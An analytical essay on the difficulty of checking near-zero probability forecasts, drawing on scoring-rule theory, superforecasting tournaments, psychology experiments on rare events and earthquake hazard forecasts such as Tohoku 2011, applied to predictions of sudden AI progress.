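Telling a true chance of 1% from a true chance of 3%, with about a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 500 independent questions. We would expect about five events if the chance is 1% and about 15 if it is 3%, so ten is a reasonable dividing line.

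A forecaster whose probabilities are too low can outscore a more accurate one over hundreds of questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%. Serafini and colleagues give formulas for the mean and variance of the gap between two forecasters' scores. If the true chance is 3%, these formulas imply that the one who says 3% needs about 800 questions for a 95% chance of leading on the Brier score, and about 570 on the logarithmic score. If the true chance is 1%, the one who says 1% needs only about 300 on the Brier score. Exposing the forecaster who is too low takes longer because the number of events varies more when the true chance is higher.

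When no event has happened, the "rule of three" gives an upper 95% bound on the true chance, *p*. The chance of seeing no event in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a bound of about 3/*n*. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 0.3% chance and none happens, the true chance could still be 3%. Confirming that it is no more than 0.3% would take 1,000 questions with no event. Confirming the superforecasters' forecasts of less than 0.5% in the METR survey would take 600.

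Forecasters have far fewer resolved questions than this about extreme AI outcomes. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions on all subjects by mid-2025. The IARPA tournaments, in which many superforecasters earned their title, had more than 400. But Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified the superforecasters, explains in *False Dichotomy Alert* (written with Lu and Mellers) that the organisers picked questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Those tournaments therefore mostly tested skill at probabilities far from zero.

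### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the extreme events that did happen doesn't solve this shortage. As *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows, their best strategy would then be to predict disaster every time.

Their simulation drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average score on a standard measure for whole probability distributions, where lower is better.

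| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, score weighted towards the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one when they counted only the quarters with very low growth or high inflation. On the high-inflation quarters alone, all four models even appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

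The remedy is to keep every case and give more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. One such score is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most *z*?", and the integral adds up these scores over all values of *z*. The weight *w*(*z*) can be 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. If *w* is 1 everywhere, the formula gives the ordinary score in the table's first two columns of figures. Because the weight depends on *z* and not on what happened, a false alarm still worsens the score. The extremist is therefore back in last place in the last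 column.

This score is still a sum of Brier scores, so it shares their weakness near zero. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave the extremes the least probability gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores often did no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at picking out the better forecast. Weighting stops forecasters from improving their scores by always predicting disaster, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes in the sample.

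Lists of AI surprises create the same dilemma. They include only events that happened, such as the Olympiad medal, the Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they make low forecasts look bad and would make anyone who gave 99% to every dramatic prediction about AI look excellent. A fair test would group questions by forecast instead of by outcome, taking every AI question to which a group gave less than 5% on a certain date and counting how many of the events happened.

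Even that test takes time, because a question about whether AI will do something by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Anyone scoring such questions in 2026 can count AI's successes so far, but won't know the failures until the deadline.

### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, objects to tournament scores for a different reason. Even a perfect probability that something will pass a threshold doesn't show how far past it the thing will go. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called using tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

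Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives a formula for the average size of events above a threshold *K*. If the chance of exceeding a large size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail, the average is *K* × α/(α − 1) for α greater than 1. Suppose an AI discontinuity of ten years or more has a 3% chance. The average such discontinuity is 15 years if α is 3 and about 77 years if α is 1.15, but a 3% forecast gets the same score either way. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo place pandemic deaths in this class.

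Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) support part of this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, where they prove that no proper score can reliably tell a heavy tail from a light one. Their proof mixes a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture then has a heavy tail, but if the share is small enough, the expected score hardly changes. They add that people usually need forecasts of something less extreme, such as the level that outcomes exceed 1% of the time, which proper scores can assess.

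Tetlock and colleagues reply that the purpose of the superforecasting programme was to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure tails. On those questions it beat its rivals by wide margins. They concede that their methods should help less as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. For extreme risks, they suggest asking forecasters for whole probability distributions and using scores such as the logarithmic one.

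They also argue that treating every possible catastrophe as urgent has a downside, which they illustrate with hypothetical curves based on forecasters' accuracy in the tournaments.

| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

If one candidate threat in 100 is real, a superforecaster who wants to catch 99% of real threats will raise about 90 false alarms for each real threat caught. Someone has to decide which alarms to ignore, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that this requires judging probabilities, whether or not anyone states them.

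Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) were not persuaded, and asked in *The Probability Conflation* whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a decision. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if the chance of a pandemic the next year had risen from 1% to 10%. The pandemic example is closer to the dispute about AI, where skilled groups' probabilities differ by factors of ten or more.

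Taleb's argument shows that a good tournament record is no evidence of skill at judging how large a jump in AI might be, but it doesn't show that superforecasters' probabilities are too low. Probabilities for clearly defined thresholds can still be checked against the outcomes of enough similar questions.

### Checking forecasts of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can get enough such questions about AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events or theory from which to derive either number, and no track record that would show whom to trust.

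They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. The numbers are this large because the two methods give different answers on only 1% of questions, and then only slightly different ones, while luck affects the score on every question.

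The numbers are this large because the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical wherever the true chance is at least 1%, so most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these have a true chance below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events would need about 1,000 questions. That is still far more than exist for AI catastrophes, but such a test is possible in fields where rare events of the same kind recur.

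Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters have reason to err on the high side, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates heavily. That reason mostly disappears under the Brier score. Neither score can penalize anyone for underestimating the chance of extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. A reader commented on their essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

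They do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on these. Forecasts of sudden acceleration fall in between. METR's question about a threefold speed-up has a definition and a deadline, but it will resolve only once.

### Reputation and herding

Forecasters also care about their rank, which can matter more to them than their average score. Many superforecasters earned that title by their rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that ranking people by score can reward them for exaggerating, even if the score is proper.

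Suppose two people compete on a single question. One believes the chance is 3%, and the other will say 1%. If the first person says 3%, they win only if the event happens, so by their own estimate they have a 3% chance of winning. If they say 0.5% instead, they win if the event doesn't happen, which raises their estimated chance to 97%. People do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described modelling the other competitors' entries as well as the games, and choosing the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

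Other rules reward people for staying close to the crowd. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that where a platform adds up scores relative to other forecasters, copying the crowd's average is never worse than skipping a question, even for someone who knows nothing about it. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus at the time, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within months by copying the median. People who do this rarely update their forecasts, so the crowd's forecast responds slowly to news.

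Where a platform averages scores instead, people do better by choosing easy questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true chance is between 10% and 90%. Forecasters therefore get plenty of practice with probabilities near zero, but on questions they chose because the answer seemed obvious.

Most of this evidence is theoretical or anecdotal, and it doesn't show how much these incentives have lowered any forecast about AI. The incentives can also raise forecasts, because a forecaster who is far behind may gamble on a high probability that nobody else has given.

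The 2022 tournament gave participants a more direct incentive to herd. Its long-term questions would take decades to resolve, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked well in some other settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament could start from them and make small adjustments. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low, later forecasts could stay close to it without new evidence to support it.

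## Experiments on how people judge rare events

Tournaments produce few fair tests of forecasts near zero, but psychologists can collect thousands of extreme judgments quickly by asking questions whose answers they already know. Their experiments have found that people are often far too sure that something is false or won't happen, but can also give a rare event too much weight once somebody describes it to them.

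### Odds of a thousand to one

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what people mean by extreme odds. In one experiment, 66 people judged which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right.

| Stated odds of being right | Errors if the odds were accurate | Actual errors |
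|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

At odds of 1,000 to 1, people were wrong almost 200 times as often as they should have been. They made fewer errors when they gave higher odds, but from the first row to the last, the stated chance of error fell by a factor of 10,000 while the actual error rate fell by a factor of less than three. Almost a quarter of the 6,996 judgments had odds above 1,000 to 1. In a further experiment, many participants were willing to bet money on their odds.

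Some of the pairs were misleading. News reports cover murders more than suicides, and about 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that murder killed more Americans, when suicide did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that the choice of questions explains much of this overconfidence, which can appear, disappear or reverse under different conditions. When they drew questions at random from a natural set, such as pairs of German cities, overconfidence largely disappeared. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones.

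The error rates in the table therefore aren't a general correction for extreme forecasts. But questions about sudden AI progress are hard and aren't chosen at random, so forecasters who answer them have little reason to expect the better result.

### Events that experts called impossible

Before the superforecasting programme, Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing people whose jobs involved political and economic forecasting. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. Events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and their "sure things" failed to happen about 27% of the time. David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) adds that neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a difference, and that many experts described even wild misses as near misses.

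Part of the 15% could come from the answer scale. According to a summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. An expert who believed an outcome had a 3% chance had to choose between 0 (0%) and 1 (10%). But if experts had rounded accurate beliefs to the nearest step, they would have given a zero only to outcomes with a chance below 5%. Rounding can therefore explain at most a third of the outcomes that happened after experts rated them zero.

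The three-outcome format also limits how far the 15% figure applies to AI. One of the three outcomes had to happen, so an outcome picked at random had a one-in-three chance. The outcomes that experts gave zero chance happened less than half as often as that, so their zeros contained real information. World energy use doubling within a year, which superforecasters gave less than 0.5%, has no such starting chance, so it would be a mistake to raise that forecast to 15% because of Tetlock's result.

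Some experts were also more overconfident than others. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes two overlapping groups: "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to many subjects, and "foxes", who combined many sources and were comfortable with uncertainty. Hedgehogs were less accurate and far more likely to call something certain or impossible. They also changed their beliefs less after unexpected results. By Tetlock's calculation, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%.

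Better conditions greatly reduce overconfidence, but less so for extreme probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in the IARPA tournament. The forecasters had regular feedback, and their scores rewarded honest probabilities. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time.

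When they were 95% sure, however, they were right only 90% of the time, so the outcomes they considered unlikely happened twice as often as they expected. When they were completely certain, as in about 8% of all forecasts, they were right just 84% of the time. Many of the wrong forecasts were made soon after a question opened, when there was still plenty of time for something to change.

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence over the following year, but people with three years of forecasting experience were no better calibrated than people with one. These figures cover everyone in Tetlock's team, not just the superforecasters, so they probably overstate the best forecasters' errors. They also describe individual forecasts, and taking a group's median removes some of the random error that pushes individual answers too close to zero.

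### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters often give a range instead of a single probability, such as an interval they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. If these intervals contain the answer much less than 90% of the time, the forecasters are overprecise, meaning too sure that their estimates are accurate.

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for 98% intervals on general-knowledge quantities. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside them, but about 43% did. More recently, Albert Mannes and Don Moore had people estimate past temperatures under rules that rewarded erring on one side. Participants shifted their estimates too little, as if they expected to be more accurate than they were. The Association for Psychological Science says the work confirms that overprecision is common and comes at least partly from excessive certainty.

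An overprecise forecaster can have an accurate central estimate and still give far too little probability to a jump. Suppose a forecast of AI's level next year is a bell curve with the right centre, but the true spread of outcomes is 1.5 or 2 times as wide. The table gives the chance of exceeding a threshold.

| Threshold above the centre, in the forecaster's standard deviations | Forecaster's chance | True chance if the spread is 1.5 times as wide | True chance if it is twice as wide |
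|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The further an event is from the centre of a forecast, the more its probability depends on the forecast's width. If the forecast is a normal distribution, doubling its width roughly doubles the chance of a result more than one standard deviation above the centre, but raises the chance of a result more than three above it about 50-fold. A forecaster who has only checked the centre doesn't know whether the width is right. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were mostly close, but forecasts of jumps could still be much less accurate.

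Real forecasts are sometimes off by this much. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 75% intervals experts gave early in the pandemic. If the experts' central estimates had been right and the outcomes had followed a bell curve, the true spread would have been at least 1.7 times as wide as the experts thought. But their central estimates were also too low. True distributions may also have heavier tails than a bell curve, which would make the table's last row too cautious.

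### Described and experienced risks

Overconfidence leads people to set small probabilities too low, but in experiments on gambles, people gave small probabilities too much weight. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a sure 5 Israeli pounds and a 0.1% chance of 5,000, which has the same average value. 72% chose the gamble. When the amounts were losses, 83% chose to lose 5 for certain rather than take a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. In both cases most people acted as if the 0.1% chance were larger than it was, which helps explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

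In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman described this pattern with a formula for the weight that a probability *p* receives in a decision:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, they estimated γ at 0.61, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5% and a 0.1% chance a weight of about 1.4%. These weights describe how much a probability affects a choice, so someone who pays too much for a 1% chance may still know that it is 1%.

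People in these experiments read the exact odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who had to discover them. Half of the 100 students read descriptions of the gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and pressed each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted.

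| Choice | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

People who had sampled were less attracted by a rare gain and less deterred by a rare loss than people who had read the odds, as if the rare event mattered less to them.

The main reason is that about half of the students would never have seen the rare event. A typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button, and the chance that a 10% event doesn't appear in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

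People need much longer records to estimate the frequency of rarer events. If many people each saw 20 independent observations, and an event had a 2% chance of appearing in each, about 67% of people (0.98²⁰) would never see it and would estimate zero. Another 27% would see it once and estimate 5%, and 6% would see it at least twice and estimate 10% or more. The average estimate across everyone would be correct, at 2%, but the median would be zero. Most people would underestimate the frequency even if they reasoned well about what they saw.

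Psychologists have disputed whether sampling explains the whole gap. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that it does, according to Barron and Ursino (2013), who conclude in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error is only part of the explanation. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even when the researchers had almost eliminated sampling error. A longer record therefore removes most of the problem, though someone who has seen the right frequency may still act as if the event were rarer.

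### Stating a probability and acting on it

The same person can overestimate how often a rare event happens and still give it too little weight in a decision. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam showed this in laboratory experiments where people repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one, and also estimated how often the rare outcome occurred. Participants overestimated its frequency, yet chose as if it were rarer than it was.

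Recent events explained part of the difference, because they affected estimates and choices in opposite ways. Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Just after a suicide bombing, people in Israel thought another attack had become less likely but behaved more cautiously.

Surveys might therefore get a higher number from forecasters than the one that guides their plans. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked about them. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, added that people who believe a probability is 0.000001% are more likely to say 0.001% than the other way round, because they rarely think about numbers so small. If so, the smallest stated probabilities may often be too high.

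### Where forecasters of AI jumps stand

Forecasters of AI jumps are more like the students who pressed the buttons than the people who read the odds, because nobody can tell them the true chance. They have some years of data on AI progress, with few jumps or none, depending on the definition. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, began to take over the field in about 2012, so the record covers roughly 14 years. If a forecaster counts no jumps in that time, the upper 95% bound on the yearly chance is about 21% by the rule of three. The record alone therefore can't justify a near-zero forecast for the next few years. A forecaster who wants a lower figure needs other evidence, such as the history of other technologies or a reason why AI progress should be smooth.

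A student who never saw the large loss may not have known that it existed, but a forecaster asked about a threefold speed-up has just read a description of one. Forecasters may also have read detailed scenarios of an intelligence explosion and other people's published probabilities. This reading could push their answers up, as in the studies where people overestimated rare events when asked about them. Lack of experience works in the opposite direction, and no experiment has measured the relative strength of the two influences for AI forecasters.

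Laboratory events are also simple. A button pays out at a fixed rate that the researcher knows, and each press is independent of the last. AI progress has none of these features, and AI itself may change the rate of progress. The students would eventually have learned the true odds by pressing more, but more years of past AI data may be of little use for predicting a period in which AI does most of the research. We can use the experiments to identify likely errors, but not to calculate how much to raise a particular forecast.

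The results on extreme confidence and narrow intervals support the idea that near-zero forecasts are too low more directly than the results on choices between gambles do, because they concern stated beliefs. They apply most strongly to one person's confident "no", and less to the median forecast of a trained group.

People also underestimate how quickly risk accumulates over long periods, a well-replicated finding that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If an event has the same chance *f* in each of *T* years, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A yearly chance of 1% becomes 63.4% over a century. Some people instead average the yearly chances and answer 1%, or decide early on that an event is "unlikely" and give almost the same answer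 for five years as for 25. Someone who gives a jump in AI progress a steady 1% chance each year should give it about 13% over the 14 years to the end of 2040.

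## Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists also have to estimate the chance of events larger than any in the local record, but they have far more data than AI forecasters. They can count thousands of small earthquakes and use a well-tested law to estimate how often large ones happen. Even so, Japan's official forecasts did not include an earthquake as large as the magnitude-9 one that struck in 2011.

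### The Gutenberg–Richter law

The law describes how the number of earthquakes falls as their size rises:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

*N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more in a given region and period, *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is close to 1 in most places. With *b* = 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer, so those of magnitude 9 or more are a hundredth as frequent as those of magnitude 7 or more.

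Suppose a region has one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more each decade. The law then gives one of magnitude 9 or more every 1,000 years, and the chance of one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/1,000), or about 3%. Suppose a modeller then assumes that no earthquake there can exceed magnitude 8.4, because nobody has recorded a larger one. The chance of magnitude 9 drops from 3% to zero, but the expected number of earthquakes above magnitude 7 in 30 years only drops from 3 to 2.9. Decades of ordinary earthquakes would not show whether the assumption was right.

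The modeller may never have thought about a magnitude 9 earthquake. The model gives it zero probability because of a setting chosen for another reason, and everyone who uses the model's results adopts that estimate.

### What Japan expected off Tohoku

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude-9 earthquake off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, caused a tsunami that overtopped sea walls ten metres high. The disaster left more than 22,000 people dead or missing, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Overview of the Disaster*.

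Two years earlier, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had updated its long-term assessment of earthquakes along this part of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The update, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009), divided the trench into areas and estimated the size and probability of the next large earthquake in each. The table shows the six areas that probably broke in 2011. The figures for Miyagi come from a separate official assessment, which Stein, Geller and Liu describe in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012).

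| Area | Expected magnitude | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Off Miyagi | 7.5 | 99% |
| Southern Sanriku, near the trench | 7.7, or 8.0 if it broke together with Miyagi | 80–90% |
| Off Ibaraki | 6.7–7.2 | 90% or more |
| Off Fukushima | 7.4 | 7% or less |
| Strip along the trench | 8.2 | About 20% |
| Central Sanriku | None given | None given |

The assessment considered each area separately, plus one pair. As the Reconstruction Agency notes, nobody had anticipated that all six might break at once. An earthquake's size depends mainly on how much of the fault breaks, so these boundaries implicitly set a maximum magnitude, even though nothing in the table explicitly ruled out magnitude 9.

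They based the boundaries mostly on about 400 years of records. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that earlier records had probably missed some earthquakes. It knew of no large earthquakes in central Sanriku and thought a future one quite unlikely, but it had too little data to calculate a probability.

Seismologists also had a theory that seemed to explain why the area had no giant earthquakes. All the magnitude-9 earthquakes known by 1980 had happened where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moved quickly, and the plate off Tohoku is older. But magnitude-9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments could measure them reliably only from about 1950, so the pattern rested on very few cases. In 2004 a magnitude-9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the maximum under the theory was about magnitude 8. Stein and colleagues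 explain that the pattern soon disappeared with better data, but Japan's hazard map still reflected the old view in 2010.

There was also direct evidence of giant tsunamis. A court chronicle describes the Jogan earthquake, which struck Tohoku in 869 and caused a tsunami that flooded far inland. *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura 2012) describes how geologists found sand left by the tsunami, in places about 5 km from today's coast. Other sand layers suggested that such tsunamis came roughly every 500 years. The team then simulated different earthquakes to see which would have flooded the same area, and estimated a magnitude of at least 8.4. They gave their results to the government in spring 2010, but the new official assessment was not due until April 2011, a month after the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami.

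Even the estimate of 8.4 was too low, partly because floodwater can travel 1–2 km further inland than the sand it leaves. Okamura defends the cautious estimate, arguing that people would have ignored a higher one without clear evidence. That is an understandable reason to publish a minimum, but anyone who treats a minimum as a best estimate will prepare for too small a tsunami.

### What the law would have predicted

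The seismologists Kagan and Jackson argue in *Tohoku earthquake* (2011) that the earthquake's magnitude should not have been a surprise. Their companion paper, *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), counts 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in the area from 1977 to 2010, or 3.2 a year, none above 7.7. If the Gutenberg–Richter law's parameter *b* is 0.96, which fits the area's data, the law gives a magnitude-9 earthquake about every 370 years, or an 8% chance of one in 30 years. If *b* is 1, the 30-year chance is 6%.

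These figures assume that the law holds up to magnitude 9, which we can't establish from local counts. Kagan and Jackson use a version of the law with no fixed maximum, in which earthquakes become much rarer above a "corner magnitude". They first estimated the corner magnitude at 7.8 using earthquakes before 2011, the largest of which was just below that. When they included the 2011 earthquake, the estimate rose to almost 11. The first estimate therefore reflected little more than the size of the largest earthquake observed until then.

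Plate movement provides better evidence. The plates off Tohoku converge by about 8 cm a year, and earthquakes have to release much of that movement. Small and moderate earthquakes release too little, so giant ones must occasionally happen. Kagan and Jackson use this argument to estimate a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 for all the major zones where one plate sinks beneath another. They also calculate that about 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more should happen worldwide per century. Five happened in the last hundred years, though they call the close match a coincidence.

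Some of this confidence comes from hindsight. In 1997 Kagan's version of the same method gave a limit of only about 8.6, and the later, higher estimates depend on different assumptions about the faults. The historical record also suggests that such earthquakes are rarer than the law implies. If none struck between 869 and 2011, the gap was 1,142 years, which has only a 5% chance if the average interval is 382 years. Other researchers have proposed average intervals of 500 to 1,000 years, which give a 3% to 6% chance in 30 years. The defensible estimates therefore ran from about 3% to 8%, which is low but well above zero.

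### Whether one earthquake can refute a map

Japan's national hazard map gave the probability of strong shaking rather than of earthquakes of a given size. Stein and colleagues report that the 2010 version put the chance of potentially damaging shaking in the Tohoku area at less than 0.1% in 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years, but such shaking occurred within two years.

*Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011) reports that Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in *Nature* that outdated beliefs had kept Japan's seismologists from recognizing the risk of the March 11 earthquake. Japan's hazard map showed the greatest danger along the southern coast, but every earthquake in Japan since 1979 that had killed ten or more people had struck where the map gave a relatively low probability. Geller wanted Japan to discard both the map and the methods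 used to make it.

Stein and colleagues make the milder recommendation that mapmakers publish their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives. They list similar surprises in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and New Zealand in 2011, which they blame on short records and mapmakers' preconceptions. They accept that a list of only the earthquakes that happened is biased against the maps, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

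Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, reply that the critics confused records of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. Iervolino (2013), in *Probabilities and Fallacies*, argues that no single earthquake can validate or refute a map of probabilities. If a map gives each of 1,000 independent places a 0.1% chance of strong shaking, the chance that at least one will shake strongly is 63%. Critics could then cite that place as evidence against the map even if all its probabilities were correct.

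This defence works for a probability of 0.1% but not for a probability of zero, because a single magnitude-9 earthquake refutes a model in which none can occur. The map's 0.1% depended on that model, so people couldn't keep trusting that figure just because unlikely things sometimes happen.

### Forecasts that were too high

The Parkfield forecast in California erred in the opposite direction. Magnitude-6 earthquakes had struck this part of the San Andreas fault about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted, with 95% confidence, that the next would come before 1993. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments scientists had installed detected no warning signs. If such earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate, the chance of at least one between 1985 and 1993 would have been about 30%.

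For both Parkfield and Tohoku, forecasters assumed that each section of a fault produces earthquakes of a typical size at fairly regular intervals. Expecting regular intervals made them almost certain of one date range at Parkfield, and they ruled out a giant earthquake off Tohoku because it didn't fit the typical sizes. Raising every probability after Tohoku would have made forecasts like Parkfield's even worse.

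Japan's forecast for the Nankai Trough, off its southern coast, shows how much such assumptions still matter. The official chance of an earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 to 9 within 30 years had been about 80%. In September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced that figure with two ranges. A model that accounts for how far past earthquakes raised the land gives 60% to more than 90%, while a model that uses only the intervals between earthquakes gives 20% to 50%. The committee could not say which model was better. People who had seen only the 80% figure could not have known that another reasonable model would put the chance at 50% or less.

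PreventionWeb's *High risk of powerful quake in northeastern Japan within 30 years* reports that the committee also raised its estimate of the chance of a magnitude-7.9 earthquake off Miyagi, in Tohoku, from almost zero to 20%. It still gave almost no chance to another magnitude-9 earthquake in the area that broke in 2011. Kagan and Jackson reject the idea that a great earthquake makes its area safe, because earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 often strike almost the same place again soon afterwards. But they have much less evidence about magnitude 9, and the sand layers suggest that giant tsunamis in Tohoku are usually centuries apart.

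### After a foreshock

Long-term earthquake forecasts change little from week to week, but short-term forecasts can rise a hundredfold in a day because they account for clustering. Each earthquake raises the chance of others nearby, and this effect fades with time.

Two days before the Tohoku earthquake, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck nearby. In Kagan and Jackson's model, this raised the short-term rate of earthquakes there to more than 100 times its long-term level. But an earthquake that happens every 350 years has only about a one in 128,000 chance of happening on any given day, and 100 times that is still less than 0.1%.

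Something similar happened off Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, where a magnitude-7.4 earthquake struck on July 20, 2025, and a magnitude-8.8 earthquake followed ten days later. As a rule of thumb, about one earthquake in 20 is followed by a larger one nearby within roughly a week, so after the first earthquake the chance of a larger one was about 5%. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, only about 4% of those larger earthquakes would reach magnitude 8.8, so the chance of one that large was about 0.2%.

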